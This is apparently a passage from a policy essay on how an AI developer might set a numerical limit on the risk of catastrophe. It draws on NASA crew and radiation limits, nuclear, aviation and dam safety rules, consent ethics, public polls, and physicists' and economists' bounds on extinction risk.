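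When NASA invited private companies to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, it published its requirements in advance. Spaceflight Now reported in December 2010 that the mean probability of losing a crew could be no greater than 1 in 270 (about 0.37 percent) for a 210-day mission. Launch and re-entry each had a limit of 1 in 1,000.

NASA's Ed Mango told Boing Boing (2011) that the agency set those separate limits because it did not want a company to argue that an excellent ascent system excused weaker protection on the way down. By then Mango was giving the limit as 1 in 500 for each phase. Two risks of 1 in 500 add up to 0.40 percent, so a spacecraft that only just met both limits would have failed the overall limit even without counting the danger in orbit. Mango said that this danger, mainly from micrometeorites and debris over 210 days, drove the overall figure.

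An AI developer could borrow this structure by setting one overall limit on catastrophic harm and a lower limit for each of biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. Strong protection against biological misuse would then not make up for poor protection against a model that evades its operators.

The number came partly from what engineers thought they could achieve. *NASA Expects Commercial Crew Providers to Achieve Safety Requirements* compares it with a risk of 1 in 90 at the end of the space shuttle programme, which makes the requirement three times as strict. Boeing and SpaceX struggled for years to meet it. According to GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, NASA documented that Boeing's system met the requirement in August 2019 and that SpaceX's did in March 2020.

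NASA accepts much greater risk for its return to the Moon. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk* (2026) gives a threshold of about 1 in 40 for lunar operations on the first two landings, and 1 in 30 for the whole mission from launch to splashdown. It puts the odds for Apollo crews at 1 in 10 and the shuttle's actual record at 1 in 70. At 3.3 percent, the Artemis threshold for a single mission is nine times the limit for a trip to the station and slightly exceeds the cancer risk NASA allows over an entire career.

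NASA has no single level of acceptable risk. It accepts more risk when the mission is harder and it values the goal highly. An AI developer could make a similar case for a model expected to bring large medical benefits, but the argument is open to abuse, since the company that wants to release the model would also be judging its value.

A similar rule for AI would require each new model to be, say, three times as safe as the last. NASA could set such a target because it had estimates of the shuttle's risk and a record of 135 flights, two of which killed their crews. A developer without a credible risk estimate for its previous model could not calculate the limit for the new one.

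### Counting years of life instead of deaths

The loss-of-crew limit of 1 in 270 looks about eight times as strict as the 3 percent cancer limit, which is roughly 1 in 33. Cucinotta and colleagues argue that the two are closer than they appear, because the deaths come at different ages. An astronaut exposed at 40 who later dies of a radiation-induced cancer loses about 15 years of life. An astronaut of the same age who dies during the mission loses about 40. They treat a death in flight as about 2.5 times as great a loss, then allow for a crew of four to six people, and conclude that a loss-of-crew limit should be about a tenth of the cancer limit. Ten times 1 in 270 is 1 in 27, close to the cancer limit of 1 in 33.

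They use this to argue for a stricter cancer limit in the future. NASA's safety advisers had suggested that sensible investment could reduce the chance of losing a crew to 1 in 750. The same factor of ten would then give a cancer limit of 1 in 75, or 1.3 percent.

The adjustment for age is reasonable, but the one for crew size is doubtful. The cancer limit applies to each astronaut separately, so a crew of four at the limit has four separate 3 percent risks. If the number of people aboard multiplies the cost of an accident, it should multiply the cost of the cancers too, and it cancels out. What remains is a comparison of expected years lost per astronaut:

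- **Loss of crew, one mission:** 1/270 × 40 years ≈ 0.15 years
- **Radiation-induced cancer, one career:** 3/100 × 15 years = 0.45 years

By this measure, the cancer limit allows three times the loss that the crew limit allows. But the crew limit applies to one mission and the cancer limit to a whole career, so the two limits allow about the same expected loss for an astronaut who flies three station missions. They are consistent in that case, though not for the reason Cucinotta and colleagues give.

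They also mention two considerations against the method. A count of lost years leaves out the nonfatal illnesses that radiation causes, unless analysts add them. And some people hold that a life has the same value at any age. If they are right, analysts should not make the adjustment.

An AI developer can use this argument mainly to correct a limit borrowed from cancer risk. People killed in a catastrophe would die soon after it, not decades later. If they lost 40 years of life on average, compared with 15 for a cancer death, a 3 percent risk of cancer death would be equivalent to a risk of about 1.1 percent (3 × 15 ÷ 40). This correction changes the limit by a factor of less than three, so it matters much less than the choice of comparator, which can change the limit by a factor of thousands.

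### Nuclear power, aviation and dams

Other industries are closer to AI in one important respect, because their accidents can kill people who had no part in the decision to take the risk. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a study by Behrens and Özcan for the think tank International Center for Future Generations, compares AI with nuclear power, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals. Behrens and Özcan chose these sectors because all four can harm the public and already have mature ways of managing risk. They acknowledge that none is like advanced AI in every important respect.

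Nuclear power provides the clearest numbers. Behrens and Özcan report that the NRC requires American operators to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and the chance of a large release of radioactive material below 1 in a million. They say France's limit on core damage is stricter but print it as "105", presumably a slip for 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Britain relies less on numbers and requires operators to show that any further reduction in risk would cost far more than it was worth.

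The two American figures reflect the layers of protection around a reactor. A damaged core is a disaster for the plant's owner, but the containment building may still protect the public, so regulators allow core damage to be a hundred times as likely as a large release. An AI developer could similarly set one threshold for the failure of an important safeguard, such as someone stealing a dangerous model, and a much lower one for mass deaths.

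The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on aircraft systems, Advisory Circular 25.1309-1, limits the probability of a catastrophic failure condition to about 1 in a billion per flight-hour. The limit covers faults in the aircraft's systems, not hijacking. Much of the danger from AI, however, comes from people who deliberately misuse a model. An aviation limit could therefore help set a limit for the risk that a model malfunctions, but not for the risk that a working model helps a terrorist.

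Such limits can come late, as they did for dams. Behrens and Özcan point out that the United States introduced safety rules for federally owned dams in 1978, after several major failures, including the 1976 collapse of the Teton Dam in Idaho. The US Bureau of Reclamation now tolerates a lower yearly chance of failure for dams whose failure would kill more people.

These limits all come with units, and converting them for AI is harder than it looks:

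| Existing limit | Unit | Probability |
|---|---|---:|
| NASA, radiation-induced cancer | One astronaut's career | 3% |
| NASA, loss of crew on a lunar landing mission | One mission | 3.3% |
| NASA, loss of crew on a station mission | One mission | 0.37% |
| US nuclear, core damage | One reactor for one year | 0.01% |
| US nuclear, large release | One reactor for one year | 0.0001% |
| US aviation, catastrophic system failure | One flight-hour | 0.0000001% |

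The aviation figure is by far the smallest, but it is a limit per hour, and a year contains 8,760 hours. If one copy of an AI model ran continuously for a year at 1 in a billion per hour, its risk for the year would be about 1 in 114,000, which is looser than the nuclear limit on large releases. If a million copies ran at once and the developer applied the limit to each separately, it would be tolerating almost nine catastrophes a year. The limit therefore has to apply to all running copies of the model combined.

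The nuclear unit is easier to adapt to AI, with risk per reactor per year becoming risk per deployed model per year. A limit of 1 in a million per year would allow a risk of about 1 in 100,000 over ten years. That ten-year risk is a hundred times lower than the 0.1 percent placeholder in the sample promise above, and the annual limit is about 3,700 times lower than the risk NASA accepts on a single trip to the station.

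Of these comparators, the limit on large radioactive releases is the closest match for an AI catastrophe. It concerns a rare event that would harm bystanders and be very hard to reverse, and a regulator, not the companies that profit from the reactors, chose the number. A developer that starts from one of NASA's limits should lower it because the public has not consented to the risk, but the limit on radioactive releases does not need that adjustment because it already exists to protect the public.

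## Adjusting the number for people who have not agreed to the risk

NASA set its 3 percent limit for astronauts, who had competed for the job. Most of the people an AI catastrophe could kill have not agreed to the risk, so a developer that adopts NASA's limit has to work out how much of the number depends on the astronauts' consent.

### What an astronaut agrees to

NASA expected some long missions to break its health standards, and it asked the Institute of Medicine, then a branch of the US National Academies, how to decide whether such missions were ethical. The Institute of Medicine's *Health Standards for Long Duration and Exploration Spaceflight* (2014) recommends six principles:

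- Avoid harm: NASA should take every feasible measure to reduce the risk, and leave safety margins where the risk is uncertain.
- Provide benefit: NASA should consider what a mission is worth to science, to society and to later astronauts.
- Balance risk and benefit: the benefits should clearly outweigh the risks.
- Respect autonomy: astronauts should decide for themselves, with all the available information.
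- Be fair: NASA should distribute risks, benefits and chances to fly equitably.
- Show fidelity: people who accept a risk for society's sake are owed care in return, including health care for life.

Consent falls under respect for autonomy, and it is valid only if the person is competent to decide, free from undue pressure and able to understand what they are accepting. Astronauts come unusually close to meeting these conditions. In one recruitment round, NASA chose 8 people from more than 6,000 applicants. The National Academies describe briefings by NASA's radiation health officer and yearly meetings between each astronaut and a flight surgeon. Astronauts may also turn down a mission, and doing so should have little or no effect on their later assignments.

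The Institute of Medicine calls the astronaut a "co-venturer", someone who shares the mission's goals as well as its dangers. This makes a limit as high as 3 percent easier to defend, because astronauts can stay on the ground if they think the risk is too high, and those who accept it get to do work they value.

### Why consent did not replace the limit

Although astronauts are well informed, the Institute of Medicine rejected simply telling them the risk and letting them choose, partly because they are "occupationally, psychologically, and culturally predisposed" to say yes. After years of training for a rare chance to fly, they may feel pressure to accept whatever risk remains. Under NASA's rules, an astronaut who refuses to take part in in-flight research could lose their place on the flight.

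Consent also has limits that better briefings cannot remove. No briefing can cover a danger that nobody has foreseen, and astronauts cannot withdraw after launch, whereas most workers in dangerous jobs can quit when conditions worsen.

The law limits consent in other settings too. The Institute of Medicine points out that a victim's agreement does not always excuse the person who injured them, and that courts may refuse to enforce a contract whose terms are grossly harmful. In American medical research, volunteers can join only studies whose risks an independent board has already approved. The reasoning is that an institution has its own duty not to invite people into undue danger, however willing they are.

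Consent therefore allowed NASA to expose its astronauts to more risk, but the agency still needed a limit. A developer whose product endangers people who never agreed to the risk has a stronger duty to set a limit, and would find a high one harder to justify.

### Who is informed and who can refuse

NASA can give each astronaut an estimate of their own risk, but an AI company cannot do this for anyone unless it has estimated the probability of catastrophe. Even if it publishes its safety tests and some of its customers read them, a person who dies in an engineered pandemic may never have heard of the model that helped cause it.

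Refusing the risk is even harder, because someone who declines to use a chatbot avoids its bad advice but remains just as exposed to a pathogen that another user made with it. Terms of service do not help, because customers who accept them can accept risks only for themselves. The developer's employees are most like the astronauts, since they know more than most people about the danger and can resign. They would still be exposed to the risk after resigning, though they would no longer contribute to it.

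The Institute of Medicine treats risks that people impose on others as a separate case. Society lets adults take many risks with their own health, but restricts smoking in public places and driving after drinking. Where people bear a risk involuntarily, the Institute recommends precaution as a "shield against unjust burden". This can mean using a cautiously high estimate of the risk and starting with small exposures. Drug developers, for example, give a new medicine to one patient and watch the response before treating a second. A company could likewise release a model to a small group of vetted users first. That would limit the early danger to the public, but the public would still not have consented to the risk.

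### Who is compensated

The principle of fidelity is based on the idea that the public cannot share an astronaut's physical risk but can share the cost of dealing with its consequences. The United States provides long-term health care to military veterans for similar reasons.

An AI company cannot take the risk off the public, but it can help pay to reduce it. Compensation after a catastrophe would have limited value, because the people killed could not receive it and the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Spending beforehand on vaccines, disease surveillance or stronger computer security would do more, and it would reduce the risk to everyone, including people who never use the model. It would not mean that those people had agreed to the risk, and a developer should count the spending only to the extent that it lowers the estimated risk.

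### Who gains

The National Academies observe that a small group of astronauts bears the risks of space travel while all of society benefits, and conclude that this imbalance gives NASA special responsibilities to protect the astronauts. With AI, everyone bears the risk of catastrophe, while the profits go to a much smaller group of investors and employees.

But the public may also gain a great deal from AI, which could speed up medical research and make expert help cheaper. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a report on a September 2026 poll, found Americans optimistic about scientific advances from AI and more inclined to slow its development than to stop it. If the people at risk are also the ones who benefit, AI looks less like spaceflight and more like surgery, where patients accept danger for the sake of their own health. On this view, a developer could justify a looser limit than the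 lack of consent alone would suggest.

The argument has force, but the relevant benefit is that of releasing a model now instead of later with better safeguards. The Institute of Medicine considers an activity unacceptably risky when there is a safer way to achieve the same goal. Suppose a model would save 100,000 lives in its first year through better medical care, and that delaying it a year for safety work would cut the probability of a catastrophe from 0.10 to 0.05 percent. If the catastrophe would kill 10 million people, the delay would prevent 5,000 expected deaths but lose the chance to save 100,000 lives, so the company should release the model. If it would kill a billion, the delay would prevent 500,000 expected deaths, so the company should wait. These figures are invented, but they show that the decision can depend on quantities nobody knows well.

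Larger benefits do not always justify more risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a benevolent planner who weighs economic growth from AI against the risk of human extinction. Even in a version where the risk seems almost negligible, the planner would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid it. The share is larger when AI makes the economy grow faster, because humanity then has more to lose.

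A planner of this kind also adds up gains and losses without considering whether the same people receive both. Unlike a surgical patient, a farmer who has no access to the model and dies in the resulting pandemic never agreed to the risk, and cures for other people do not compensate the farmer.

Radiation protection deals with this conflict in two steps. The ICRP, the international advisory body on radiation, says governments or national authorities should judge whether an activity brings "an overall benefit in the broadest sense to society", which need not mean a benefit to each individual. Activities that pass this test must also keep each person's dose below a limit. An AI developer could follow the same order, requiring large public benefits for release without letting them exempt a system from the risk threshold.

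### The gap between workers and the public

The ICRP's limits for planned exposures are an average of 20 mSv a year for people who work with radiation and 1 mSv a year for members of the public. The public limit does not count natural background radiation or medical treatment. According to the Institute of Medicine, the International Atomic Energy Agency proposed a limit of 500 mSv for emergency volunteers trying to prevent a catastrophe, provided that they understand and accept the danger.

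Applying the twentyfold gap between workers and the public to NASA's 3 percent gives 0.15 percent, or about 1 in 670. The calculation is simple, but other defensible versions of it give different answers:

| Basis for the reduction | Workers | Public | Ratio | 3 percent becomes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ICRP limits, per year | 20 mSv | 1 mSv | 20 | 0.15% |
| ICRP limits, over a 50-year career and an 80-year life | 1,000 mSv | 80 mSv | 12.5 | 0.24% |
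| American limits, per year | 50 mSv | 1 mSv | 50 | 0.06% |

The lifetime version arguably fits NASA's figure better, since that was a career limit too. But none of these ratios measures the value of consent alone. The public includes children, who are more sensitive to radiation, and its members do not wear dosimeters or have regular checks. Those would be reasons for a lower public limit even if everyone had agreed to the exposure.

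The result also depends on a high starting point. The Institute of Medicine reports that the US Supreme Court, in a case about the chemical benzene, treated a 1 in 1,000 (0.1 percent) risk of death over a working life as plainly unacceptable. A limit of 0.15 percent for people who have not agreed to the risk would be looser than the level the Court rejected for workers who had chosen their jobs.

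Spread over 80 years, a 0.15 percent risk of death comes to about 1 in 53,000 a year. For a person living near a nuclear plant, that falls between the two limits used by Britain's nuclear regulator. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) reports that the regulator considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. But few people live near any one plant, and a 0.15 percent risk to all 8 billion people would mean 12 million expected deaths.

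The 0.15 percent figure therefore illustrates how much consent might matter, but no developer should adopt it as a limit for catastrophic harm. It does not account for the number of people who could die together, which needs a separate adjustment. Dose limits also govern small exposures that regulators expect to happen, whereas an AI catastrophe is closer to a reactor accident, so the American limit on large radioactive releases remains the better starting point.

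### Protecting the person most at risk

Even when the average risk is low, some people can face a much higher one. NASA's 600 mSv limit accounts for this, because a dose low enough for a 35-year-old woman should be low enough for every other astronaut.

The National Academies supported this choice but described its drawbacks. Older men could no longer accept doses that an individual assessment might have allowed. Women gained more equal access to missions but could also receive more radiation than before, because NASA switched from an upper percentile to the mean at the same time. If NASA had kept the old percentile and based the single limit on the same woman, her permitted dose would have stayed the same and a 55-year-old man's would have fallen.

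Equal access has a scientific benefit too. The Institute of Medicine warned that if NASA kept women off early missions because their risk was higher or less certain, it would learn less about the effects of spaceflight on women, and that uncertainty would then justify keeping them off later missions.

NASA's rule does not protect the most susceptible individual. A 35-year-old woman with an inherited sensitivity to radiation could face a greater risk than the model gives for her age and sex, and American law bars NASA from using personal genetic information to manage that risk. Public radiation limits in Britain have also been based on groups, but ones defined by circumstances. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* describes a rule for nuclear waste sites that applied to the "critical group", typically between a few and a few hundred people whose habits or location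 put them most at risk.

For AI, the critical group would depend on the type of catastrophe. In a pandemic, it might be elderly people, those with weak immune systems, or people in countries that receive vaccines last. If a cyberattack shut down a power grid, people who rely on ventilators or dialysis at home would be among the first to die. If humans lost control of an AI system altogether, perhaps no group would be clearly safer than the rest.

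The choice of group can decide whether a release meets the threshold. Suppose releasing a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a pandemic that would kill 1 percent of the world's population but 8 percent of people over 75. The average person's risk of death from the release is 1 in a million, but for someone over 75 it is 1 in 125,000. A developer that limited individual risk to 1 in a million would meet its limit for the average person but exceed it eightfold for people over 75.

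NASA can also keep a particular astronaut off a mission, but a developer cannot exclude vulnerable people from the risks of a model it releases. It can only make the release safer for everyone or hold it back. A developer that sets a limit on individual risk should therefore calculate that risk for the most exposed group under each type of catastrophe and publish the highest result. This limit would be in addition to the one on the catastrophe itself.

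### Legislation as a substitute for consent

No company can ask 8 billion people for permission. Governments already accept some risks on their citizens' behalf when they license power stations or airports. A legal limit on AI risk would have a better claim to public authority than one chosen by a company, and voters could replace the legislators who passed it.

Many Americans seem to want the government to take on this role. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Americans had little confidence in either main party to manage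 AI.

Even a trusted legislature can consent only for its own country, so the US Congress cannot accept a risk for people in Nigeria or Indonesia, who might die in the same pandemic. An international agreement would cover more people, but governments would still be consenting for them, and some of those governments were not elected. If legislators have passed no law, a company cannot treat that as approval.

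### Public deliberation

A developer or regulator could instead bring together a group of ordinary people, give them time to question experts, and ask them what risk they would accept. The Institute of Medicine cited a precedent from Oregon, which held meetings with citizens before deciding which health services to fund from a limited budget. The institute also suggested that NASA invite public comments on proposed health standards through the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

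The idea that the public should help decide what counts as safe enough is old in engineering. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces it to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, who held that analysts had to consider public attitudes and values as well as technical evidence. The paper criticises AI safety frameworks for failing to establish what risk the public finds acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also suggests consulting the public when setting a limit.

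Developers have been slow to take this up. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies partly on whether they had consulted the public or sought guidance from regulators about their risk tolerance. At least one company scored zero on this criterion because the assessors found no evidence of either.

Deliberation gives people a chance to understand the question, which a telephone poll does not. But the organiser chooses the experts and writes the briefing, and a company that wants to release a model has an interest in both. An independent body should run the process, and the company should commit in advance to explaining any departure from the process's conclusions.

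### What surveys can tell a developer

Surveys reach far more people, but pollsters have mostly asked people how likely they think a catastrophe is or how much it worries them. Neither answer gives a risk threshold, because someone can think a catastrophe is very unlikely and still find the risk too high.

The polls that come closest ask people to choose between safety and something else they want. Public First polled Americans online for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026, and the Russian state news agency Sputnik reported the results in Chinese in *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026). Forty-three percent of respondents said it would be acceptable for the United States to fall behind other countries in AI if that was necessary to make the systems safer, while 37 percent would take the risk in order to lead. Separately, 48 percent favoured pausing the development of more advanced systems,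 and 31 percent wanted development to continue.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stronger controls on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults about AI that could match human experts. A majority thought developers should never build it, or should build it only after confirming that they could control it and make it safe. Taken literally, "confirming" that a system is safe implies a risk threshold of zero, which no developer could meet. Respondents may have meant something closer to the confidence they have in an airliner, but we cannot tell from their answers what probability they had in mind.

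There are good reasons not to turn such answers into a number:

- Opinions can move quickly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who had chosen to attend a discussion at Harvard. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment was already 50.5 percent beforehand, and estimates rose after that single event.
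- Alarming answers may not reflect firm priorities. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a poll of 3,008 registered American voters. It found that 27 percent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues.
- The news affects the answers. Sputnik notes that the Politico poll took place in a week of public debate, after two Anthropic employees had put the chance of AI destroying humanity within ten years at 10 percent.
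- All these respondents were American or, in the Harvard case, attending an event in the United States, while the risk falls on the whole world.

A more useful survey would describe a model's expected benefits and ask respondents for the highest chance of a specified catastrophe, over a specified period, that they would accept and still allow the model's release. The possible answers would start at zero, and the survey would show the odds in several forms, since many people find it hard to compare 1 in 10,000 with 1 in a million. AI companies can afford to run such a survey. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025 and plans to repeat its survey regularly, eventually in other countries.

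Even a well-designed survey would not give the developer everyone's consent. If the median answer was 1 in 100,000, up to half of the respondents would have wanted a stricter limit, and the others could not consent for them. A company that stayed within 1 in 100,000 would therefore still be imposing a risk on people who had refused it. The survey would be better evidence against a limit than for one, because a company that tolerated a risk of 1 in 1,000 could no longer claim that the public accepted it.

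## Adjusting the number for a harm that could strike everyone at once

Suppose that 100 astronauts each have an independent 3 percent risk of dying from radiation-induced cancer. About three of them will probably die, years apart, while NASA keeps flying and doctors learn from each case. Now suppose instead that the 100 live together on a station with a 3 percent chance of exploding and killing everyone aboard. Each astronaut's risk is the same, and the expected number of deaths is still three. But there is now a 97 percent chance that nobody dies, and the chance of losing all 100 has risen from less than 1 in 10¹⁵² to 3 percent.

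NASA's 3 percent limit describes individual risk, so it does not distinguish separate deaths from a single disaster that kills everyone, such as the explosion of a space station with its crew aboard. The worst AI catastrophes would be disasters of this second kind. A 3 percent chance of an event that kills all 8 billion people means the same 240 million expected deaths as a separate 3 percent risk for each person, but the event would leave no survivors to learn from it. A developer that has already lowered its limit because the public has not consented therefore has to lower it again to account for the size of the disaster.

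It is much harder to say how far to lower the number. Published figures for a tolerable risk of human extinction range from 1 in 10²² a year to 97 percent.

### Why the size of the disaster matters

The Bureau of Reclamation's *Governance and Guidelines* (2019), a manual chapter on dam safety, separates the risk to the most exposed person from societal risk. Society expects events with greater consequences to be less likely, and new laws usually follow when large disasters happen more often than people will tolerate. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) applies the same idea to chemical plants. According to HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, inspectors judging whether a safety measure is worth its cost must consider "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

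The case for treating simultaneous deaths as worse than separate ones is much stronger when an event could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to recover. For smaller events, it is fair to object that 1,000 deaths in separate accidents are as bad as 1,000 deaths in one. A population that loses a tenth of its members in each generation can replace them, but one with a 10 percent chance of losing everyone in each generation has only about a 0.5 percent chance of lasting 50 generations. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) makes the related point that people can partly hedge against their own deaths by having children, but not against extinction.

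### Extending a limit for dams to the whole world

The Bureau of Reclamation uses two guidelines for its dams. The first limits the chance of failure to 1 in 10,000 a year, which protects the most exposed person even if few others are in danger. The Bureau traces this figure to British rules for offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988.

The second guideline limits annualized life loss, which is the yearly probability of a failure multiplied by the number of people it would kill, added up over all the ways the dam could fail. The guideline value is 0.001 deaths a year. A dam whose failure would kill ten people reaches it at a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. For deadlier dams, the tolerated probability falls in proportion to the deaths:

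| Deaths if the event happens | Tolerated yearly probability |
|---|---:|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 10 million | 1 in 10 billion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 8 trillion |

This line is risk-neutral, since every row allows the same 0.001 expected deaths a year. A society that dreaded large disasters would want a steeper line. If the tolerated probability fell with the square of the number of deaths, starting from the same first row, the limit for 8 billion deaths would be about 1 in 6 × 10²¹ a year.

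The lower rows of the table go well beyond what the Bureau of Reclamation intended. Its *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) apply only to the agency's own 360 dams and dikes, and disclaim any view on how much risk society should accept in exchange for benefits. The agency's usual method for estimating deaths draws on about 60 past floods, none of which suddenly engulfed a very large city. The agency also assesses each facility separately, even when two dams threaten the same city, so the guideline was never a cap on total risk. If all 360 facilities were exactly on the guideline's line, the expected total would be 0.36 deaths a year.

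When a dam fails, the rest of the country can send help and rebuild, but a global catastrophe leaves no unaffected region to do so. The last row is therefore best read as a test of consistency. A developer that tolerates a yearly extinction risk above 1 in 8 trillion accepts more expected deaths from its model than the bureau's guideline allows from a dam.

### Kent's bound for particle colliders

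In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start a new particle collider, and some people feared it might destroy the Earth. Physicists focused on the "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would fuse with ordinary atomic nuclei and grow until it consumed the planet. They had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible, but two groups also looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it, and astronomers do not see stars turning into strange matter. One group used the evidence from stars to calculate that the chance of the collider quickly destroying the Earth during its ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million, which it called "a safe and stringent upper bound".

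In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent multiplied that probability by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. No government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people, so the bound alone could not show that it was safe. The true risk may well have been zero, but Kent argued that anyone who relies on an upper bound should be willing to go ahead even if the risk is as high as the bound allows. The other group had described even a bound of 1 in 5,000 as comfortable, and withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it.

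Kent then asked what bound would match existing policy on radiation. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board wanted nuclear waste sites to keep reducing the yearly risk to the people most exposed until it was below 1 in a million. The accidents in question would typically kill fewer than ten people, so Kent assumed five:

**10⁻⁶ per year × 5 deaths = 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths per year**

**5 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ (6 × 10⁹ people) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year**

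The second line converts the same number of expected deaths into a probability of an event that kills everyone. Kent justifies this step with risk aversion. People buy insurance even though the odds favour the insurer, because they would rather accept a small certain loss than risk a large one. By the same reasoning, a small chance of killing 6 billion people is at least as bad as certainly killing the expected number. It could be much worse, so Kent treats 10⁻¹⁵ as a ceiling and says the acceptable risk should be far below it.

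That figure gives no weight to future generations. Kent includes them by supposing that 10 billion people, each living 100 years, could inhabit the Earth for another billion years:

**10¹⁰ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 10² years per life = 10¹⁷ lives**

This is 10 million times the number of people alive at any one moment, so the bound falls to 10⁻²² a year. Kent supports this adjustment by noting that the radiation board gave future people at least as much protection as people alive now. But the board was protecting future people from leaking waste, and extinction would prevent them from existing. Kent concedes that it is hard to say who bears that loss.

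The starting point is also open to question. One in a million was the risk level at which waste site operators could stop looking for improvements. The board's absolute limit was 1 in 100,000, which would give a bound of about 10⁻¹⁴. The dam guideline gives a bound about 200 times looser than Kent's because it allows 0.001 expected deaths a year instead of 0.000005.

A further objection is that these calculations leave out the benefits of taking the risk. Kent accepts that fully weighing the risks against the benefits might show that 10⁻¹⁵ is too strict. But a laboratory that relied on this argument would have to say that its experiment was worth the danger, whereas Brookhaven had told the public that the danger was negligible.

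Some of those involved at Brookhaven and at CERN, the European physics laboratory, preferred an "asteroid test". Asteroids large enough to threaten human survival strike the Earth about once in 100 million years, which suggests a natural extinction risk of 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ a year. Under this test, an artificial risk below 10⁻⁹ is acceptable. Kent replies that one danger does not justify adding another. An industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not defend itself by saying that many more die of natural causes. Kent is right, and the asteroid test has the same flaw as matching the natural rate of cancer.

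### Compton's three in a million

During the Second World War, scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. By Buck's account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower.

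Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, rejected the story in 1976. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", he said. When Kent asked him about it in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head". The surviving technical report supports Bethe. It argues from established physics that a runaway reaction would not occur, and it gives neither a probability nor the means to calculate one. However, it recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

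Bethe's denial undermines the estimate, but three in a million may still have been the highest risk Compton would accept, since he never disputed Buck's article. AI Impacts calculates that this limit meant about 7,000 expected deaths among the 2.3 billion people alive in 1945. Compton told Buck that it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity, yet his limit for a single project was 3 billion times higher than Kent's yearly bound.

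An AI developer can adopt Compton's limit but cannot rule out a disaster by calculation, as Bethe did. The physicists could do so because they understood nuclear reactions well enough, and AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a highly capable model will behave.

### The case for accepting far more risk

The benefits of AI can greatly change how much risk people will accept. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist quoted by AI Impacts, has said he might accept a risk as high as 2 percent if AI would answer humanity's greatest questions. Economists have tried to work out such tradeoffs systematically.

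Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year of use. Society should keep using it until:

**value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ extinction risk**

The right-hand side is 10 ÷ 1, or 10. The left-hand side is about 6 in the United States, where a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. As people grow richer, they have more to lose, so the left-hand side rises until it reaches 10 and society stops.

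How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra wealth loses its value. At a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. Society should then use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer with a 1 in 3 risk of extinction. At a risk aversion of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 percent and a total risk of 4 percent. If the extinction risk is 2 percent a year instead of 1, the right-hand side is only 5 and society should never start. Jones made up both annual risk figures for illustration.

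In a second version, Jones treats extinction as a single gamble at the moment society adopts AI, and calculates the highest risk worth taking:

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite wealth adds little in the lower rows because wellbeing there has a ceiling. In Jones's figures, at a risk aversion of 2, present wellbeing is 6 and no amount of money can raise it above 7. Risking 6 to gain 1 makes sense only if the chance of losing is below 1 in 7, or 14 percent. Ordinary growth would deliver part of the gain anyway, which halves the tolerable risk to about 7 percent. The benefit of longer life has no such ceiling, so the tolerable risk is much higher if AI also cures diseases.

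Jones acknowledges that the model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. The model therefore leaves out the difference between individual and societal risk that this adjustment is meant to capture.

### How the value of life changes the answer

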